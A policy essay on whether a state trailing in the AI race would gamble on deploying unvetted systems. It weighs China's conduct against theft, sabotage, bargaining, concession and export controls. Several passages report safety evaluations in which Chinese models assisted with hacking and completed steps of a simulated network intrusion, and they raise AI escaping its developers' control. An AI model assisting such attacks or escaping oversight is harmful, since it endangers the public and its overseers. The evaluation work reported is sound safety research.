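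Some of China's progress also depends on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Analysts replied that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. To the extent that the accusation is true, China is closer to the frontier than it could stay on its own.

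Other states are further back than China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China and all other states shared the rest. Gulf states have been offering energy and capital to attract foreign developers. The European Union announced in April 2025 that it meant to become a global leader in AI, but no European model has reached the frontier. Russia has no developer near the frontier. China is therefore the only trailing state with enough chance of winning to make the gamble a realistic option.

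### Has the Chinese government ordered anyone to take risks?

A government that was gambling might order developers to skip tests, put systems into weapons or power grids before anyone had evaluated them, or punish people who caused delays.

China's government has done more to delay its chatbots than to rush them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Chinese chatbots were well behind ChatGPT at the time, so a government desperate to catch up would have had good reason to let them launch sooner.

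But those assessments deal mostly with political and other forbidden content. A national framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could use an unvetted model to design its successor without breaking those rules.

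The evidence on hasty deployment is more worrying. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Chinese city governments and hospitals were installing the company's models. That August, the central government set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Officials who must meet that target may not wait for careful evaluations. But a faulty chatbot in a hospital would do local harm, and installing it would not help China win a race to superintelligence.

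Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. These agencies do not publish what testing they do before using it. Military use is not limited to the trailing state, however. The Atlantic Council notes that AI use was confirmed in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran.

Beijing is not known to have punished an AI developer for spending too long on safety. It has also been willing to accept delays for other reasons. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, because they wanted the companies to use Chinese ones. If the government had expected the race to end soon, it would probably have let companies buy every chip they could get.

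### How careful are Chinese companies?

The companies look less careful than the government. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. But none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent.

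Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had similar weaknesses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

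An article in Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. Both sources may be biased, since the article's author wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" and CAISI is part of the US government. But Britain's testers also found Kimi K3's safeguards weak, and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 credit where it did well.

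These tests mostly measure whether a model will help a criminal, and don't measure whether it would escape its makers' control, the danger that matters most here. When GLM-5.2 appeared, the American model it roughly matches had been in public use for six months without causing a catastrophe, which is somewhat reassuring.

Weak safeguards can also result from a shortage of resources. Suppose an American laboratory has 700 units of computing power, a Chinese one has 100, and each devotes 5% to safety. The American laboratory then uses 35 units for safety and the Chinese one uses 5, even though they give safety the same priority. Cutting the Chinese laboratory's share from 5% to 1% after it fell behind would look much more like a gamble. No public figures show whether any Chinese company has done this.

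But scarcity is only a partial excuse. Publishing test results takes few resources, and Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.2's safeguards. In May 2024 the company, then called Zhipu AI, joined an international pledge to publish a plan for managing severe risks by February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

Z.ai has commercial reasons to hurry that are unrelated to national defeat. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. It also has many rivals at home. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. A Chinese company that delayed a release for more testing could lose customers to another Chinese company, even if China were ahead.

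The habit of publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, raises a separate problem because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of its release, and the British and American testers had only preliminary results four days before that deadline. Publishing weights exposes the public to a real risk, but it is an odd way to seek a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States can download the model too.

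### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They see none of the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI policy, who argues that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In early 2025 Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found no clear statement from the Communist Party about seeking that kind of dominance. AI was one of several major priorities, and the Party seemed most interested in particular applications.

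Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side, an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". The previous month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Wu doesn't speak for the state, so the more serious challenge is the Jamestown Foundation's argument that the Party itself is pursuing AGI. Since 2017, official policy has been to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

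China wants to lead in AI, and parts of its industry want superintelligence. The case that its government would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to get there first is much weaker. But Rendall and colleagues can only describe what is visible, and a secret programme would not be visible from outside until it was well advanced.

China's restraint so far is also weak evidence against the theory, because the theory is about states that expect to lose. In October 2026 an official newspaper said the gap had never been smaller. If China's leaders believe that, they have no reason to gamble yet.

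That belief may be harder to hold after the autumn's results. The Huxiu article describes Chinese AI as struggling with a shortage of computing power and American efforts to stop distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. CAISI and its British partner tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 before these reports, so comparing those results with tests of the next Chinese models could show whether companies become less careful as they fall behind. Huxiu also lists areas where Chinese companies still do well, including video generation, small models that run on phones, and industrial uses, and a country with other ways to succeed has less to fear from losing at the frontier.

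### The same argument in the leading state

Americans have used the race as an argument against AI safety rules for years, even while their country was ahead. In 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation" (quoted in Mateusz). In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry so much that China made faster progress.

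*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and collects examples from 2025:

| Date | Statement or decision |
|---|---|
| 23 January | President Trump treats AI safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership" |
| 11 February | Vice President Vance warns in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry |
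| 13 March | OpenAI tells the government that China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
| 22 May | The House of Representatives passes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never becomes law |

Most of this isn't gambling for resurrection, because the speakers did not expect to lose. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown and insisted that the United States led everyone. His position resembles that of the leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the leader gives up safety to stop a close rival from passing it.

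OpenAI's warning comes closest to fitting the theory, because someone who believed the warning might expect to be behind by 2030. But the company was asking for policies that would also benefit its business, and it did not argue that a higher risk of catastrophe was worth accepting. The argument has also changed very little as the gap has narrowed and widened. If fear of defeat were driving it, it should have become less urgent when the American lead grew.

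The leading state's conduct still affects the trailing one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

### What would a warning sign look like?

The most telling conduct would be a change in how a government treats safety soon after bad news about the race. Each of the following could point to a gamble, although each has other possible explanations:

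| Conduct | What else might explain it |
|---|---|
| The government exempts a particular system from tests that others must pass | The tests were a formality |
| Officials or engineers lose their jobs after asking for more testing | A dispute over money or loyalty |
| An unevaluated system gets control of weapons, a power grid or its own development | Too much confidence in the system |
| The country's best models stop appearing in public | Fear of theft or misuse |
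| The state gathers scarce chips into a single project | Ordinary economy |

A sign of gambling should worry outsiders more if it is rare among states that are not gambling. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a state has begun to gamble. If 60% of gambling states become more secretive, but so do 30% of other states, new secrecy raises that estimate only to about 10%. If 50% of gambling states exempt a system from its tests, but only 2% of other states do, an exemption raises the estimate from 5% to about 57%.

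Timing can make an ambiguous sign more serious. A Chinese decision to stop publishing model weights would mean little on its own, since most American companies already keep theirs private. It would be much more alarming if it came a week after an American breakthrough, while the Chinese government was also moving engineers from testing to development.

Some gambles would leave almost no public trace. A laboratory that let an unvetted AI system run its research would not need to release anything or ask for an exemption. Outsiders might learn of it only from a defector, or from a sudden jump in the laboratory's AI capabilities that new chips could not explain.

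## What could a trailing state do instead, and what would lead it to?

A trailing state that expects to lose the AI race has options besides gambling on an unvetted system or waiting for defeat. It can steal or sabotage its rival's work, bargain for a share of the benefits, rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence, prepare to absorb the shocks that AI brings, or concede. The gamble makes sense only if it is better than the best of these options.

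Even a slightly better alternative can make the gamble not worth taking. With a 20% chance of winning and a loss from defeat of 0.5, the highest tolerable risk of catastrophe is 20%. If another course would cut the state's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.45, that limit falls to 10%. If it would cut the loss to 0.4, the gamble is not worth taking even with no risk of catastrophe. This assumes that a state whose gamble fails can't then go back to the alternative. If it can go back to the one with a loss of 0.4, the loss from defeat also falls to 0.4, and the limit is 13%.

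### Stealing the leader's work

A trailing state could turn to theft, which is cheap and has worked before. Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The first Soviet bomb copied an American design that had already worked, which also lowered the risk of failure. A state that stole a vetted AI model might likewise get a safer system than it could build in the same time.

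Stealing the leader's model narrows the gap but doesn't put the trailing state ahead, and it helps little if the leader has already turned its lead into lasting power. The trailing state also needs chips to run the stolen model.

Theft could also make a gamble more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that if secrets become impossible to keep, a laggard that had no hope may become just capable enough to be dangerous. A state with a temporary lead would also have a reason to use it before theft erased it. The paper's model doesn't include theft, so these points are arguments, not results from the model.

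### Sabotage and attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to turn to sabotage, and they hope that the prospect of it will deter any state from making a hurried bid for dominance. Such a bid would endanger rivals whether the state lost control of its AI or succeeded, so the rivals could try to disable the project, by anything from a covert operation that spoils a training run to a physical attack on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

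For a trailing state, sabotage replaces a risk of AI catastrophe with a risk of war. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of halting the leader long enough for the attacker to catch up, which would halve the attacker's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25. If the attack also has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as an AI catastrophe, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected loss is 0.45. That is lower than the 0.5 from accepting defeat and the 0.475 from a gamble with a 20% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of war is 20% and the chance of halting the leader is unchanged, the attack is no better than accepting defeat.

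The critics mostly doubt that states could carry out such threats at the right moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that MAIM requires each state to observe the other's progress, which is harder than its proposers acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with an earlier proposal for an international agreement enforced, if necessary, by air strikes on rogue data centres. That proposal works only if states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before smarter-than-human AI appears. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also rejects the idea that mutual sabotage would produce stability.

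Others object to the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. That may justify the policy morally, but it doesn't make it safe, because each side could sincerely believe it was defending itself, and a leader who expected sabotage might hurry to finish development first.

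Trailing states may also be less likely to attack than to be attacked. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

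The early nuclear age fits that judgement. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union spied and built its own, and people in the leading state, the United States, openly discussed preventive war. An attack can also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium. A leading state whose data centres were attacked could hide the next ones, and its rival would then know even less about when the race might end.

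### Bargaining for a share

A leading state might pay a trailing one to stop racing, but a simple payment deal is hard to sustain. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the trailing state can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows until the trailing state is no longer a threat, and then it has no reason to keep paying. The trailing state expects this, so it resumes racing while it still can. The leader expects that too, so the deal may never start.

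*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests that the leader compensate the laggard with technology instead. In the paper's model, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap therefore stays the same size, and the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. Both sides also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives methods that have already worked.

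The deal depends on the size of the gap. In one of their examples, the gap is measured in discoveries and losing the race costs four times as much as winning it is worth:

| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

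A deal is less likely when the laggard is close behind, because it thinks it can win, or far behind, because the leader has little reason to share with it. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, there is no deal at any distance, because the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share. Surprisingly, high stakes can therefore help the two sides reach a deal. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. In some versions of the model, a deal is possible even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

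The historical support comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but states without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also deserve some credit, and that some studies find states more likely to seek the bomb after receiving help with civilian nuclear technology.

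Technology-sharing is better suited to preventing a desperate situation than to resolving one, because it is harder to imagine it working in the last stage of an AI race. In the model, nobody knows which discovery will win the race, and each new one has the same chance, so a laggard can always expect more sharing. If it learned that its rival was one step from victory, it could expect almost no more, and its threat to resume racing would soon be worthless.

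Paying a laggard could also encourage racing. A leader will pay only a state that might catch up, so one too far behind to get an offer has a reason to race until it gets one. Root finds that dangers which accumulate for everyone could also give rivals a reason to cooperate by supporting nonproliferation.

### Nuclear weapons and resilience

A trailing state with a secure nuclear arsenal can try to ensure that it would survive losing the race. If Fearon is right that advanced AI won't overcome nuclear deterrence, the state only has to keep its arsenal hidden. That is cheap for Russia or China, but most other countries have no such arsenal.

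A frightened state might protect its arsenal in dangerous ways. Safety Not Guaranteed cites President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". A state that feared AI could destroy its command system might delegate launch authority in a similar way, or launch in a crisis while it still could. Nuclear weapons would then reduce its need to gamble on AI, but would also increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

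Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents, attacks and economic disruption. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could let the runner-up overtake the winner. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon. The winner of the sprint starts the marathon first, but it has used up resources in the sprint and is also the first to suffer accidents. A later adopter can learn from the winner's mistakes.

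In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up has 5% lower losses from AI accidents and disruption. If AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and the winner's losses are 95, the winner gains 5 a year. The runner-up's losses are 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year and overcomes a two-year head start in about four years. It catches up this quickly only because the losses nearly cancel the benefits. If the winner's losses are 20 a year, the same 5% advantage takes more than 160 years to close the gap.

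Jackson's example is a simple projection and doesn't measure how harmful AI will be. It also assumes that the winner leaves the runner-up free to compete, but a state considering a gamble may fear that the winner won't. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, address that fear more directly. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The case for these policies rests on argument, but the policies carry little risk of backfiring, and a country would benefit from most of them even if it won.

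### Conceding, as the Soviet Union did

In the 1980s the Soviet Union, the trailing superpower, gave up much of its competition with the richer United States. Its economy was growing slowly, and its armed forces consumed perhaps 15% of output or more, a far larger share than in the United States. An American journalist who met Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, in 1983 reported him saying that the country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondering whether it could have one without a political revolution. In 1986 the price of oil, a major Soviet export, fell by about half.

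Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, chose to retreat. In 1987 he agreed with the United States to eliminate both countries' medium-range land-based missiles, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many. He announced a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988, withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In 1991 he signed the START I treaty, which limited each side to about 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads.

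Economic decline explains why Gorbachev needed to save money, but German leaders in 1917 were also running out of resources, and they gambled. Gorbachev was much safer than they were. Thousands of nuclear warheads protected his country from invasion however far it fell behind. President Reagan's plan for a missile shield had threatened to weaken that protection, but Soviet scientists advised that extra missiles and decoys could defeat the shield at a fraction of its cost. Gorbachev had also replaced many of his rivals in the leadership and expected reform to strengthen the Soviet system, so he didn't need to gamble to avoid personal ruin.

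Gorbachev's beliefs mattered as well. He thought security had to be mutual, and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened his fear of nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether a more conventional leader under the same economic pressure would have retreated as far. Decline made some retreat likely, but it didn't require him to give up Eastern Europe without a fight.

The case shows that a superpower can lose a technological competition without taking a desperate risk. But it is a hard example to recommend to other leaders. Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and by the end of the year he was out of office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Xi Jinping reportedly complained to Communist Party officials in 2012 that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist its collapse. A ruler who shares that view will see concession as more dangerous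 than Gorbachev did.

### Sharing the prize and guaranteeing security

Making defeat less terrible is the most promising way to discourage a gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it is the only one of these changes that never raises the minimum risk of disaster. In the simple formula, reducing the harm of defeat from 0.5 to 0.3 more than halves the risk a trailing state would tolerate.

The size of the share matters. In Tan's model of two equal states, one deploys early if

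$$(1-2S)\,\pi V > I$$

where, as before, S is the loser's share of a prize worth V, π is the chance that the AI is safe, and I is the cost of deploying. With the earlier numbers, a quarter share raises the value of V at which the state deploys only from 2 to 4. Equal shares remove the incentive completely. If a catastrophe would cost each state 20, Tan's formula puts the share needed to prevent deployment that is too early for the two states taken together at about 48%.

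A state that is well behind might settle for a much smaller share, because it is less likely to win the whole prize. If it has a 10% chance of winning and would get nothing if it lost, a guaranteed 15% share is worth more on average, even if the gamble carries no risk of catastrophe.

The winner would have to keep its promise after winning. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty that redistributes the profits of AI afterwards, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. Reagan offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union, but at the 1986 Reykjavik summit Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. The leader could make the promise more believable by sharing some benefits during the race, as Stafford and Trager propose, or by giving the trailing state control of chips and power plants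 that it could keep.

Security guarantees have the same weakness. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. American alliances have probably helped to persuade countries such as Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons, but they protect those countries from other states, while a trailing state in an AI race would need protection from the state making the promise.

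The models therefore support making defeat less harmful to the trailing state more clearly than the historical cases do. A guarantee that the trailing state later comes to doubt may be worse than none, because the state would discover its mistake when the leader was strongest and it had the least time left to respond.

### Sharing safety methods

A leading state could give its rival better ways to test and control AI, so that a gamble would be less likely to end in catastrophe. But the rival might then gamble when it would otherwise have waited. Safety Not Guaranteed shows when this effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the gain in safety.

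In the paper's example, defeat is 30% as bad as disaster, and each state can choose between its most powerful version of the technology and a weaker one with a 5% risk. The race starts with one state behind. Solving the model for different levels of danger gives these results:

| Risk from the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Neither deploys while one is behind; if they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
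| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful version | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17.1% |
| 6% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 6.4% |

When the danger of a single deployment is 22%, fear keeps both sides patient. Reducing it to 16% makes the race more than four times as likely to end in disaster. Further reductions lower the total risk, because the states are already taking every risk they can, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

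Bitter enemies have less room to become more reckless. If defeat is 60% as bad as disaster, both states already deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk is below about 30%, so any safety improvement from there lowers the total risk. Sharing safety methods may therefore be most useful with a rival already determined to gamble, and most likely to backfire with one that is hesitating. Safety Not Guaranteed suggests that researchers should sometimes wait until a method removes most of the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the dangerous one.

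The paper proves the result for certain settings when the states are level, and finds it numerically when one is behind. Nobody has measured whether governments would respond this way to AI. More encouragingly, in the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead. The locks made accidents less likely without making a nuclear attack more attractive. Methods that prevent theft or accidental activation of an AI system may be similarly safe to share, but a method that made an untested system seem ready to deploy would be riskier.

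### Export controls

Restrictions on advanced chips could weaken a trailing state enough that it gives up, or frighten it into gambling. It is more likely to give up if the restrictions reduce its chance of winning more than they increase its fear of losing.

An earlier example from Safety Not Guaranteed gave a weak trailing state a 3% chance of victory and an 11% chance of disaster from a single attempt. The state would gamble at the last moment if its cost of defeat was above 0.79. If export controls cut its chance of victory to 1% and left the chance of disaster unchanged, that threshold would rise to 0.92, and a state with a cost of defeat of 0.85 would no longer gamble. But if the controls also convinced that state that its rival meant to subjugate it, its cost of defeat might rise to 0.95, and it would gamble.

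Two states whose rivals restricted their imports acted in opposite ways. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had imported about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had stocks for two years at most. Its leaders knew they were unlikely to win a long war, but their fleet would soon be unable to fight at all, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The Soviet Union faced Western controls on advanced technology for four decades, and its leaders eventually retreated.

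The Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal and no deadline, while Japan was running out of oil and lost some of its ability to fight every month. A country under chip controls is closer to the Soviet position, because chips aren't used up as oil is. It can keep using the chips it has and learn to make its own. This would be less true if AI started to improve so fast that a few months without new chips could decide the race.

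Controls that leave a trailing state with no hope of winning may still leave it able to cause a disaster. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the losing state's technology can also cause the disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both invest less in safety. If defeat is 90% as bad as disaster and both states' systems affect the risk equally, they may invest 45% less than if only the winner's system affected it.

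Loosening controls could also be dangerous. If a state has no hope of winning, helping it catch up partway may bring it close enough to gamble, although closing the gap entirely might make it cautious. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against using their model as a general argument for either policy, and suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

### Revealing who is ahead

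If rivals could see each other's capabilities, a state far behind might stop competing, while two close states might cut safety to get past each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that which effect is larger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains little, and openness makes the race safer because laggards learn that they are far behind. Openness makes the race more dangerous when a small lead nearly settles it.

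In one charted example of the model, openness becomes riskier than secrecy once decisiveness passes 6. At that level, in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning, and a state with a lead of 0.5 has a 95% chance. A race probably becomes more decisive as it nears its end, since by then the states know what they have to do. The model therefore implies that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer late.

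Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | Race for long-range missiles, high risk |
| Capabilities visible | Space race, high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

The missile race is the most instructive example. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give way, but the United States built missiles faster. When the supposed missile gap proved false in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had revealed its true numbers, the Americans would have had less reason to hurry.

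But the four cases only illustrate the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination, and some don't fit well. South Africa, for instance, was far behind the superpowers in nuclear technology, so calling its gap small is questionable. Building more missiles is also different from skipping safety tests.

The recommended timing is hard to follow for AI. Inspections that reassure both sides for years could eventually reveal that one of them is about to win, and set off the last-minute deployment they were meant to prevent. Ending the inspections at that point would reveal almost as much. An agreement on openness would therefore need to specify from the start what the leader would offer its rival when the race was nearly over.

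### A safe way out for the leader

Safe exile could give a ruler who fears prison or death more to lose from a catastrophe. If it lowered his personal cost of defeat from 0.9, as in the earlier example, to 0.4, the risk of catastrophe he would accept for a 10% chance of winning would fall from 90% to 6.7%. If he thought his hosts had only an even chance of keeping their word, he would accept a risk of about 19%.

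Rulers have reason to doubt promises made to them in return for giving up power. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 during a civil war and accepted asylum in Nigeria. In 2006, after Liberia's new government asked for him, Nigeria gave him up, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for aiding war crimes in Sierra Leone. His departure had helped to end the war, but his arrest showed other rulers that an offer of asylum might not last. Gorbachev kept his freedom, but inflation soon made his pension almost worthless, and in 1992 the Russian government took back most of the building it had given to his foundation.

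The argument for safe exits rests on Goemans's theory of how leaders behave in losing wars and on cases like these, none of which involves an AI race. A guarantee of safety is more believable if the ruler leaves for a country that doesn't depend on his enemies and has its own reasons to protect him, as Saudi Arabia did when it sheltered Uganda's Idi Amin until his death in 2003. Downs and Rocke identified the danger that a leader who can count on a safe exit will take more risks in the first place. Offering exile only once defeat is close limits this danger, but after a few such offers, other rulers would come to expect one.
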